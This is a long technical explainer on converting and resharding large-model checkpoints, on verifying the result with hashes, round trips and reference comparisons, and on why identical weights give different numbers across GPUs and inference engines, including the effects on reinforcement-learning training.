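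The other files in the folder can also be dangerous. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw the firm found in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. One added field in `config.json` could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even when the user had turned off remote code. The flaw was in released versions for about six months, until March 2026, and affected users who had installed the optional `kernels` package. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes another weakness in the library, which loaded the random-number state in a training checkpoint as an unrestricted pickle file. It mainly affected people with older versions of PyTorch. An inference file doesn't need the random-number state, so a well-designed converter would never open it.

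### Reordering the attention heads

A converter can make mistakes that leave every name and shape correct. The clearest example is in attention, which uses three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the results set how much of each token's value to mix in. Several units called heads do this in parallel. In many recent models, several query heads share one key head and one value head.

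Consider a layer with four query heads and two key-value heads. Query heads 0 and 1 use key 0 and value 0, while query heads 2 and 3 use key 1 and value 1. Each head is a block of rows in the weights, say 128 rows. Megatron stores all eight blocks in a single matrix of 1,024 rows, in this order:

q0 q1 k0 v0 q2 q3 k1 v1

This order supports tensor parallelism, according to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.common.combined_projection.combined_qkv*. If two devices each take half of the matrix, each gets two query heads and the key and value they use. The order also makes resharding convenient because a program can cut the matrix between groups and join the pieces end to end.

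Hugging Face's library uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values, with 512, 256 and 256 rows. An engineer who didn't know Megatron's row order might cut its combined matrix after rows 512 and 768.

| Matrix | Rows | Correct contents | Contents after a plain cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | q0 q1 q2 q3 | q0 q1 k0 v0 |
| Key | 256 | k0 k1 | q2 q3 |
| Value | 256 | v0 v1 | k1 v1 |

The three matrices have the right names, shapes and number types, so the inference engine would load them without an error. The cut also hasn't lost or changed any numbers. But only three of the eight blocks are in the right place, so the model's output would probably be nonsense.

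A correct converter calculates where each block is. If *r* query heads share each key-value head, a group has *r* + 2 blocks. Counting from zero, the positions are:

query head *h*: (*r* + 2) · ⌊*h* / *r*⌋ + (*h* mod *r*)

key head *g*: (*r* + 2) · *g* + *r*

value head *g*: (*r* + 2) · *g* + *r* + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod gives the remainder. With *r* = 2, query head 3 is at position 4 · 1 + 1 = 5 and key head 1 is at 4 · 1 + 2 = 6, which matches the order above.

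The converter has to get the numbers of heads from the configuration, because a matrix of eight blocks could also hold six query heads and one key-value head. The plain cut is correct for a model with one key-value head, since such a model has only one group. An engineer who tested a faulty converter only on such a model would think it worked.

### Other differences between models

Rotary embeddings cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. They encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers within each query and key, but programs differ in which numbers they pair. In a head with eight numbers, Meta's original Llama code pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, while Hugging Face's library pairs 0 with 4, 1 with 5 and so on. Hugging Face's Llama conversion script therefore puts the rows of each query and key head in the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7. The two versions are easy to confuse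 because they may come in the same download. A guide from AWS shows a folder for Llama 3 70B with 30 safetensors files and, in a subfolder, Meta's eight original files. A test with a one-token prompt would not reveal the difference, because a token that can attend only to itself gives the same result whatever its query and key are.

Megatron normally adds unused rows to the embedding table to round the vocabulary size up to a multiple of 128 times the degree of tensor parallelism. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which become 50,304 without tensor parallelism and 51,200 when eight devices share the table. A converter has to remove the extra rows, and their number depends on the cluster that trained the model. Some chips need padding added instead. SambaNova's *Checkpoint modification* lists five models, including Qwen2.5 72B, whose tensors need padding or duplication so that the company's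 compiler can split them evenly. The converter in AWS's *Checkpoint Conversion* has a setting for repeating key-value heads, which is useful when there are more devices than heads.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the vocabulary. A safetensors file may store this matrix only once, under one of its two names. NVIDIA's loader checks which names refer to the same parameter in the model, so it can fill in the missing name but still report an error if a tensor is absent. Finding out whether a model has tied embeddings can also be awkward. NVIDIA's *Adding New Model Support in Megatron-Bridge* points out that in models that handle images, this setting may be at the top level of `config.json`, while the number of layers is in a separate section for the text part.

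Mixture-of-experts models can store their experts separately or stacked in one large tensor. The published checkpoint of Mistral's Mixtral model keeps them separate, but Hugging Face's current code for the model uses the stacked form, so the loader has to merge them. The experts' numbers can also change. *bridge.models.conversion.param_mapping*, NVIDIA's reference for Megatron Bridge's conversion rules, gives an example with eight experts split evenly across two devices. The converter must number the first expert on the second device 4. If it used 0, the model would send tokens to the wrong experts.

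Layers may also need renumbering. MaxText, Google's training library, groups the layers of Gemma 2 in pairs, so its layer 3 corresponds to layers 6 and 7 in the Hugging Face version.

Programs also differ in whether they store a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. MaxText's rules for moving OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to the inference engine vLLM include a list of tensors to transpose. Forgetting to transpose a non-square matrix will cause a shape error. A square matrix has the same shape either way, so the program can load it incorrectly without a shape error.

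A few conversions involve arithmetic. Normalisation layers multiply numbers by learned scales that are often close to 1, and some programs store the difference from 1 instead of the scale. Megatron Bridge has a rule for converting between these conventions. The conversion can lose information in BF16, where adding a stored difference of 0.001 to 1 gives exactly 1. MaxText's functions for Gemma 2 also rescale some weights. For these tensors, a check that every original number appears in the output would wrongly report an error.

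### How much of a converter is specific to one model

Most of the code in Megatron Bridge is the same for every model. This shared code finds the shards, moves them between GPUs, joins or splits them, and reads and writes files. The code specific to Alibaba's Qwen3 family consists of seven settings and 23 rules. Twelve of the rules are for optional layers that predict several tokens ahead, so an ordinary Qwen3 model needs only 11. Nine of the 11 pair one name with another, one splits the combined query-key-value matrix, and one splits a pair of feed-forward matrices that Megatron stores together. For a model with 36 layers, these 11 rules produce all 399 tensors in the Hugging Face version.

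As with the layout descriptions for resharding, engineers can write a list like that without seeing the real weights, and reviewers could read it in a few minutes. NVIDIA's *Contribute a New Model to Megatron Bridge* asks for a basic test in which the new code loads a tiny checkpoint. It also tells contributors to keep a new model's code in its own folder and to change shared files only when that would be useful to several model families. This is close to what a fixed pipeline would need, which is one large program that rarely changes and a short list of rules for each model.

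But the shared code does change when a new kind of layer appears. An older version of NVIDIA's reference lists two special rules for combined tensors, one for query-key-value matrices and one for feed-forward pairs. The current version adds rules for stacked experts and for newer designs such as Mamba, which processes text without ordinary attention. If no existing rule fits a model, engineers have to write a new one in Python, which would need a fresh review. MaxText has a table of names for each model, but it also uses model-specific functions for padding, reshaping and scaling, so reviewers would have more code to check each time.

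LoongForge is a training framework built on Megatron. Its *Model Checkpoint Conversion for VLM* describes general scripts for converting models that handle images, which take a separate file of conversion rules for each component. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an engineer runs four commands to convert the language model, the image encoder and the parts that connect them, then a fifth to merge the results. InternVL needs its own script for the connecting part, and mixture-of-experts models need a different script for merging, instead of the general one. Each of the first four commands writes a temporary copy of its component, which needs protecting until the last lines of the script delete it.

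SambaNova provides a shared engine and a separate package for each model family. An engineer can print the planned operations before running them, and can choose to have the run stop if an operation has no effect, which usually means the checkpoint and the package don't match. The packages replace an earlier tool that took about five minutes for an 8 GB checkpoint and about an hour for 140 GB. At the second rate, the 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model would take about 14 hours. Nobody would need to watch a run that long, and systems that spread the work over many machines are far faster.

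SambaNova recommends running the conversion on the user's own machine or workspace, wherever the checkpoint's storage is accessible. That is reasonable for a company adapting an open model, but with secret weights it would give whoever runs the command access to a complete copy. The same program could run in a weight enclave, because the user supplies only the input and output locations and perhaps a few settings.

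Checking whether the result was right would be harder. SambaNova warns that using the wrong package can produce a checkpoint that loads normally but gives incorrect output. Its final check compares tensor names, shapes and number types with a list of what the compiled model expects. A query matrix that wrongly contained a key head and a value head would pass this check.

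## How can a rewritten checkpoint be shown to be correct?

Resharding, renaming and reordering each have only one correct output, so a program can check the result bit for bit. This is much stricter than SambaNova's check of names, shapes and number types.

Rounding from FP32 to BF16 changes the numbers by a fixed rule, which is usually to pick the nearest BF16 value and, in a tie, the one whose last bit is 0. For example, 1.01171875 is exactly halfway between 1.0078125 (1 + 1/128) and 1.015625 (1 + 2/128). The correct result is 1.015625, because 2 is even and so its last bit is 0. A converter that just dropped the extra bits would give 1.0078125. Over a whole model, it would get about half the weights wrong, each by less than 1%. The model would probably still work well enough for nobody to notice, but a bit-for-bit comparison with a correct converter would show the mistake.

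Even conversion to an 8-bit format can be checked byte for byte once the rule for the scaling factors is fixed. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) compares two programs that convert weights to MXFP8, a format in which each block of 8-bit numbers shares a scaling factor. Their outputs agreed byte for byte on 252 matrices from the model Qwen3-8B, with 6.95 billion numbers in total, but this doesn't show that the rule produces a good model.

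### Counting the numbers

The simplest check is to count the values in the checkpoint before and after the rewrite, leaving out padding and duplicates. This catches a missing tensor or leftover padding, but not much else.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a faulty conversion that passed this check and several others. The developers were expanding a model from 9 billion parameters to 120 billion, and an early version of their converter saved the tensors under the old model's names. The loader skipped the unrecognised names, left those parts of the new model with random weights and reported success. The file existed and was the right size, the parameter count was right, and training started normally. The only sign of the error was the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, which was about 2.95 at the first step instead of about 2.55. The developers now start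 from the new model's list of names, and the loader stops if any is missing.

The file wasn't damaged after the converter wrote it, so a check for damage would have passed too. It's safer to check the weights after loading. Amazon's system for validating training, described in *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fills every parameter with NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number", before loading the checkpoint. Any parameter that the loader skips is still NaN afterwards.

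### Hashing whole tensors

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing even one bit of the data changes the hash, so a program can compare two copies of a huge tensor by comparing their 32-byte hashes.

After resharding, hashes of the files or shards won't match even if everything is correct. For example, a matrix might have the rows (3, 1), (4, 1) and (5, 9), and a toy hash might join the numbers into one long number and take the remainder after dividing by 97. Layout A gives each of two devices a column, while layout B gives each of three devices a row.

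| Data | Numbers in order | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| Layout A, device 0 | 3 4 5 | 54 |
| Layout A, device 1 | 1 1 9 | 22 |
| Layout B, device 0 | 3 1 | 31 |
| Layout B, device 1 | 4 1 | 41 |
| Layout B, device 2 | 5 9 | 59 |
| Whole matrix, row by row | 3 1 4 1 5 9 | 73 |

The two layouts have no shard hashes in common, but a program that reassembles the matrix and reads it row by row gets the hash 73 from either one. If it wrongly joined layout A's columns end to end, it would hash 345119 and get 90. The matrix would still have six numbers with the same sum, so checking the count and sum would miss the mistake, and only the hash would reveal it.

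*TAO* (2025), which describes a way to settle disputes over whether a computer ran a neural network correctly, explains how to hash a whole model. The program sorts the tensors by name and hashes each one's bytes together with its number type, shape and stride (the spacing of its elements in memory). It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in groups, then hashing the results, until one hash is left. If two models' final hashes differ, the program can trace the difference back through the tree to the tensor that differs. A resharding check should use a standard stride, because two devices can store the same matrix with different strides.

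Some existing tools hash files and others hash tensors. The documentation for *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool for a common inference format, says whole-file hashes are unsuitable because a file's metadata can change while its tensors stay the same. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, lists a hash for each file. That list is enough to show that nobody has altered a published model, but a resharded copy would need a new one.

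Hashes can also reveal that a checkpoint has the wrong label. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) uses checkpoints saved at many steps to study how Pythia, a public family of models, changed during training. The project required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. Some files for the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because they were identical, despite being labeled as different training steps. They were the right size and loaded normally.

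Format conversion is harder to check this way because the tensors change. Megatron's combined query-key-value matrix has one hash, and Hugging Face's three separate matrices have three others, so comparing the hashes can't show whether the conversion was correct. A program has to convert the result back and compare its hash with the original, or get the correct hashes for the converted matrices from another source.

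### Converting there and back

Converting the result back to the original format and comparing it with the source is called a round trip. skills.sh's *Parity Testing for Megatron Bridge* recommends it as the first test of a new set of conversion rules, and it doesn't need a GPU. The next test repeats the round trip with the model divided among several GPUs. (If the conversion rounds FP32 to BF16, the original digits are gone, so the program has to compare the result with a rounded copy of the source.)

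Wen and colleagues use a round trip that includes the training software. Their program loads the released model, trains it for one step with the learning rate set to 0, and exports it. Every update is multiplied by the learning rate, so the exported weights must be identical to the originals if the conversion is correct.

But a round trip can pass when the conversion is wrong. In the earlier example, a plain cut through Megatron's combined matrix put a key head and a value head in the query matrix. A reverse converter that joins the three pieces end to end would still recover the original matrix exactly. The test checks only that the reverse converter undoes the conversion, so it will pass a wrong reordering as long as the reverse converter undoes it.

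Wen and colleagues found a mapping error in how one training framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The framework swapped the rows and columns of a square matrix in each of the 32 experts, which left the matrix's shape unchanged, so no shape check detected the error. Training began with a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a probability of about 23%, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million, which is much worse than guessing at random. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training. A round-trip test would also have passed if the export had swapped the matrices back.

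Amazon's AI agent found this error by reading the conversion code, and a comparison with the model's reference implementation confirmed it. The system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 of them caused no error message. Ten of the 61 were conversion faults, and five of those were silent.

### Comparing with a reference

To catch a mapping that is wrong in both directions, a program needs to run a forward pass through the converted model and compare the output with that of a trusted implementation using the original checkpoint. The skills.sh guide recommends this check after the round trips. The comparison needs a tolerance because the two implementations may round differently, but a serious mapping error usually makes a large difference to the output.

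The test prompt has to use the parts of the model that might be wrong. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, each token uses four, and the model spreads its tokens evenly. A prompt of *n* tokens then leaves an expected (31/32)<sup>*n*</sup> of the experts unused, which is about 73% for 10 tokens and 4% for 100. Wen and colleagues note that NVIDIA's verification checklist for Megatron Bridge includes a comparison on one prompt. That prompt should be long when the model is a mixture-of-experts model.

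This test can use made-up weights. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) describes a converter that transposes matrices, regroups attention heads and changes the rotary-embedding order. Its tests create small made-up checkpoints and compare the converted model with a separate implementation that reads the original format. The largest relative error was 0.00000063. The developers also tried seven deliberately wrong mappings, and the tests caught them all. Tests like these can't show that a full-size checkpoint converted correctly, but engineers can use them to check the conversion rules before the converter handles any secret weights.

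Another option is to write a second converter independently and compare hashes of the two outputs. This checks the real weights exactly, provided the two converters don't share a mistake. They might, because their developers can overlook the same unusual part of a model. Wen and colleagues found that two frameworks had both left out a large table when exporting Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal that fault if both converters had it.

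The inference software can also misuse weights that arrived correctly. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* describes a fault in which the inference engine vLLM used an out-of-date layout for the experts. An audit found that all 69 parameters matched, and only a separate self-check caught the problem. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports less dangerous failures in tools that prepare models for phones and other devices. Two of the five defects it describes gave no error during export, but the software meant to run the models rejected the files.

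### Resuming training and watching the loss

Developers have often relied on the training loss to check resharding. Wan and colleagues tested ByteCheckpoint this way on a 13-billion-parameter text model. The loss continued smoothly when they increased pipeline parallelism from four to eight and, in a separate test, tensor parallelism from one to two. In two further tests they also enlarged the training batches, which made the loss fall faster and the comparison less useful.

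Their strictest published loss comparison comes from a real 175-billion-parameter training run on 2,080 GPUs. When the run resumed on the same layout, the loss was exactly the same as before. Such a match is strong evidence that the weights are right, and if it lasts for several steps, the optimizer data is probably right too. But the test is only fair if the layout hasn't changed, because GPUs in a new layout add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Even a perfect reshard can then give a slightly different loss.

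Lian and colleagues had to allow for this when they tested Universal Checkpointing. They trained a 350-million-parameter model for 100 steps, moved it to ten other layouts and trained each version for another 100 steps. They say the losses stayed within 0.02 of the original run's and attribute the differences to rounding, but their figures show gaps of up to 0.08. At the first step after the move, all ten losses were 0.013 to 0.038 above the original run's 7.849. Rounding alone would probably change the loss by less than that in a single step. The cause may be harmless, such as different random numbers during training, but you can't tell from the loss whether every weight was right.

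Lian and colleagues also resharded a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a 42-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and the loss curves lined up each time. This is good evidence that the method works on real models. A hash check should be easy to add, because the system already rebuilds every tensor in full.

Small faults in the optimizer data are particularly easy to miss. In one framework, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count when training resumed. Wen and colleagues measured losses that differed by up to 3.7% from those of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. NVIDIA's checklist allows a resumed run to differ by 1%. That limit would have caught this fault, but not one that changed the loss by 0.5%, which is 25 times the normal variation. Amazon's system instead compares each device's data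 bit for bit with what that device held when the checkpoint was saved. This check was the first to find all five of the resumption faults, none of which produced an error message.

### Damage from faulty hardware

Even a perfect converter can produce a bad checkpoint if a disk or chip corrupts the data. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises several studies of this. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 MB of permanent corruption. At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint would contain about 17 KB of bad data on average, though errors tend to cluster, so most copies would probably be clean. Another study followed 1.53 million disks for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches. These are old figures for ordinary storage, so they are only a rough guide to today's risk.

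Processors can make silent mistakes too, and the same work cites an estimate from Meta that about one in 1,000 machines is affected. To find damage, developers sometimes scan weights for NaN and infinity. *Orion* (2026), which describes software for training models on Apple's Neural Engine, reports adding such a scan after a faulty file writer produced garbage weights that loaded without an error. But most corrupted numbers look normal. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, and only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced NaN or infinity. The training loss isn't a reliable warning either. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that it often looks normal while hardware faults change what a model learns.

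Hashes catch this kind of damage if there is a good copy to compare with. The training system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* regularly hashes copies of the model that should be identical. This mainly catches errors in a GPU's arithmetic circuits, which its memory's error correction doesn't cover. A conversion pipeline could likewise round the weights on two machines and compare the results.

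If a weight changes before the program computes the hash, the hash will match the damaged version. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that hashes a model directly in GPU memory, so a pipeline could record the hashes before the weights pass through ordinary memory, the network and storage.

### What a person needs to see

Nobody needs to look at the weights to run the exact checks, which produce counts, hashes and a pass or fail for each tensor. The SHA-256 hashes for the 399 tensors in the Qwen3 example would take up about 13 KB, and nobody could reconstruct the model from them. A signed manifest could carry the hashes from one job to the next.

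Software can also act on a check's result. In the reinforcement-learning run described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), each inference machine downloads a checkpoint in pieces, reassembles it and compares its SHA-256 hash with the one from the training machines. If the hashes differ, the machine discards the checkpoint and tries the next one.

An engineer has to fix a faulty conversion rule, but the name of the failed tensor will often show which rule to check. The engineer can then reproduce the fault on a small made-up checkpoint. Testing the real conversion requires a forward pass with the real weights, but the program can run it inside the weight enclave and report only the size of the difference.

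## Why do the same weights give different numbers on different hardware?

Two chips can hold weights with identical hashes and still give different outputs. A forward pass is mostly multiplication and addition, so it would have one right answer if computed exactly. But computers round after nearly every step, and chips and software differ in what they round, when they round it and the order in which they add.

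### Addition depends on order

With its eight significant bits, BF16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties gives 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets a different answer:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

More precision makes these errors smaller but doesn't get rid of them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in ordinary Python arithmetic, which uses 64 bits. It takes eight numbers that should cancel to exactly 0, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

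Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. An accelerator splits this sum into groups so it can add many terms at once, and the grouping affects the result.

### Where chips and software differ

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. A library for matrix multiplication has many kernels, which group the terms differently, and it picks one to suit the chip and the shape of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Even on a single GPU, repeating the search produced different settings for one shape, because the best candidates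 were almost equally fast.

Chips also differ in the width of the accumulator, the register that holds a running total. NVIDIA's GPUs do most matrix arithmetic in units called tensor cores. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that these don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. With 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds four products before it rounds, while the A100 adds eight. The V100's accumulator keeps 24 bits, the A100's keeps 25, and the newer H100's keeps 26. If three products are 1, 2<sup>-24</sup> and 2<sup>-24</sup>, the V100 cuts off both small products when it lines them up with the 1, so it gets 1. The A100's extra bit preserves them, so it gets about 1.00000012.

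Other companies' chips follow their own arithmetic rules. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) report in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that AMD's MI100 adds small groups of 16-bit products exactly and rounds once at the end. It also handles the very smallest numbers in FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits than BF16 but a much smaller range. AMD's next generation doesn't support those numbers. In *Apple Neural Engine*, a reverse-engineering study of the accelerator in iPhones and Macs, Bryngelson (2026) added 1,024 ones to 4,096. The right answer is 5,120, but adding the ones one at a time in FP16 would give 4,096, since each is too small to change the total. Apple's chip gave 5,116 because it rounds within groups of four numbers but keeps the overall total in a wider register.

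Fused operations also cause differences. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only at the end. Suppose a program squares 1.0078125 in BF16 and subtracts 1.015625. The answer is 0 if it rounds the square before subtracting, but about 0.00006 if it fuses the two steps.

Functions such as exponentials usually have no exact floating-point result, so chips approximate them with tables or formulas. Apple's chip uses tables for activation functions, which neural networks apply between matrix multiplications. These tables are accurate to about half the gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers. But they turn an invalid result (NaN) into an ordinary number, so a fault that would be obvious on a GPU could look like a normal output.

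Compilers and libraries sometimes change the precision without warning. Apple's compiler accepts tensors labelled FP32 or BF16, but the chip does the multiplication in FP16, whose largest value is 65,504. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, matrix multiplications labelled FP32 typically run in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 mantissa bits instead of 23. PyTorch has a setting to prevent this, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programming, so engineers have to change those separately.

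Splitting a model across devices also changes how sums are grouped. If four devices share a sum, they produce four partial totals, and eight devices produce eight. The software can combine these totals in several ways. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that one common method, which passes totals around a ring of devices, can give results that depend on how many requests the system is processing.

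### Batch size

That dependence also exists on a single GPU. An inference server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but this would leave cores idle when the batch is small, so kernels often split each sum among several cores. The same request can then get slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

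Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on the open model Qwen3-235B by requesting 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long. It set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token, so the answers should have been identical. Instead, the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a forward pass doesn't normally use operations whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first. The unpredictable order in which cores finish, a popular explanation, would therefore not account for different numbers in ordinary inference. When the lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it got the same bits each time. Batch size can change the results on servers with CPUs or TPUs, as it can on GPUs.

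The company wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when a token attends to 1,000 others, the kernel might always split them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of blocks based on how many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings and 55 seconds with the new kernels. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

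vLLM and another widely used engine, SGLang, soon adopted the approach, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Gond and colleagues found that it could be expensive on a busy server. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

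Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. The method works well when few requests need repeatable answers, but *CoRun* (2026) found that it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed them, as in model evaluations and reinforcement learning.

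### How a rounding error changes the text

Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The model must have given the two continuations almost equal probabilities, so a tiny change in the numbers could change which one ranked higher.

A model gives every candidate token a score, and the gap between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 0.06 means one token is about 6% more likely than the other. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models in BF16 and found that moving to another GPU typically changed the gap between the top two tokens by 0.063. This usually doesn't change which token ranks first, because the median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But at about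 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1.

A long answer has many chances to reach such a position. If *p* is the chance that the top two tokens swap at any one position, the chance that two answers have diverged after *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

The measured gaps suggest that *p* is very roughly 0.3% in BF16, which makes the chance of divergence about 26% after 100 tokens and 95% after 1,000. In the tests, between 31% and 100% of problems had different answers on at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark.

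Once two generated texts differ, they rarely match again, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues compared answers from the same GPU at different batch sizes. Often hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most answers had almost no matching stretch after it. Generated text is therefore a poor way to compare two chips. It's better to give both chips the same tokens and compare their scores at each position.

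Higher precision makes swaps rarer but doesn't rule them out. For small gaps between the top two scores, the number of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the rounding error, so an error ten times smaller means about ten times fewer swaps. *MarginGate* (2026) saves work by rechecking a token only when this gap is small.

These differences can also affect benchmark results. Cooper and colleagues cite *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size in BF16. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

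Sometimes the difference comes from the prompts rather than the hardware. Llama 3.2's prompt template normally inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model different prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that this could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. They held the date constant for their measurements.

### Matching the bits on different GPUs

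Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable on one kind of GPU, but another kind may still give different ones. Khattak and colleagues say that software can't make the matrix units of different chips give the same results, because the differences are built into the hardware.

Cooper and colleagues avoided this by not using tensor cores for the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic. Their kernels convert BF16 weights to FP32 and use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the IEEE standard. The order of addition depends only on the matrix shapes. In seven test cases, the results were bit-for-bit identical on the A100, L40S and H100.

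They then ran whole models on four benchmarks. An earlier method, LayerCast, also computes in FP32 but leaves the order of addition to NVIDIA's library, and up to 0.51% of problems still had different answers. With the new kernels, only one problem did. It had a tie between two tokens, and the difference came from an attention kernel that they hadn't replaced. The new kernels were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but they don't use tensor cores, the fastest part of the chip.

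Cooper and colleagues say that matching bits across different vendors' chips is still an open problem. Their method needs standard FP32 arithmetic, but Apple's accelerator, for example, multiplies only in FP16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that a model can be repeatable and still be wrong, so matching bits wouldn't prove that the model was right.

### Two generations of Apple's chip

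Bryngelson compared the accelerators in Apple's M1 and M5. Their results for any single operation differed by at most one unit in the last place, the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. For FP16 numbers just above 1, that gap is about 0.001.

To see whether such differences build up, Bryngelson trained a small network on both chips to recognise handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After 300 steps, the M1 version was right on 908 of 1,000 test images and the M5 version on 907. The gap had been two images at steps 50 and 150, so it didn't grow steadily.

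Changing the loss scale on the M1 alone made a bigger difference than switching chips did. This training setting multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero. Three values gave 907, 908 and 910 correct answers. This suggests that the difference between the chips was harmless for this network, but a digit classifier is a much easier case than a language model that generates thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

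### When the trainer and the inference engine disagree

These small differences have done the most obvious damage in reinforcement learning. The basic method assumes that the trainer gives each token of an attempt the same probability as the inference engine that generated it. But the two use different kernels and often different parallelism layouts, so their probabilities differ even if every weight was copied correctly.

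The standard remedy is importance correction, which multiplies each update by

*w* = π(*y*) / μ(*y*)

where π(*y*) is the trainer's probability for the attempt *y* and μ(*y*) is the engine's. Both are products over all the tokens, so small errors can add up. If the trainer rated each of 4,000 tokens 0.1% less likely than the engine did, *w* would be about 1/55. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but long attempts can still have extreme values of *w*. Many systems therefore cap the ratio or throw out attempts that exceed a limit. With a limit of 3, a ratio of 5 would count as 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

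Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward collapsed partway through the run that did not correct for the difference between the trainer's probabilities and the engine's. Training went smoothly in the run that used importance correction, and also in the third run, for which the company changed the trainer so that its probabilities matched the engine's bit for bit.

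Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler fix in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, which was to switch both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits to BF16's seven, so its neighbouring numbers are eight times closer together. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The problem had been the disagreement between the two programs rather than any noticeable loss of mathematical ability from BF16, since the model's benchmark scores were similar in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

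They tested the remedies on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A good training method should bring the model close to 100% on these. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

| Format | Correction | Best training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16 | Per token, with a cap | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
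| BF16 | Per attempt, discarding extreme ratios | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | Simple importance correction | 99% | Stable |

On the 2024 AIME, which wasn't part of the training, the stable BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. Qi and colleagues estimate that the BF16 corrections add about 25% to training time because they need an extra forward pass. They also point out that the corrections leave a mismatch at deployment, because training optimises the weights for the trainer's arithmetic, while users get outputs computed with the inference engine's arithmetic.

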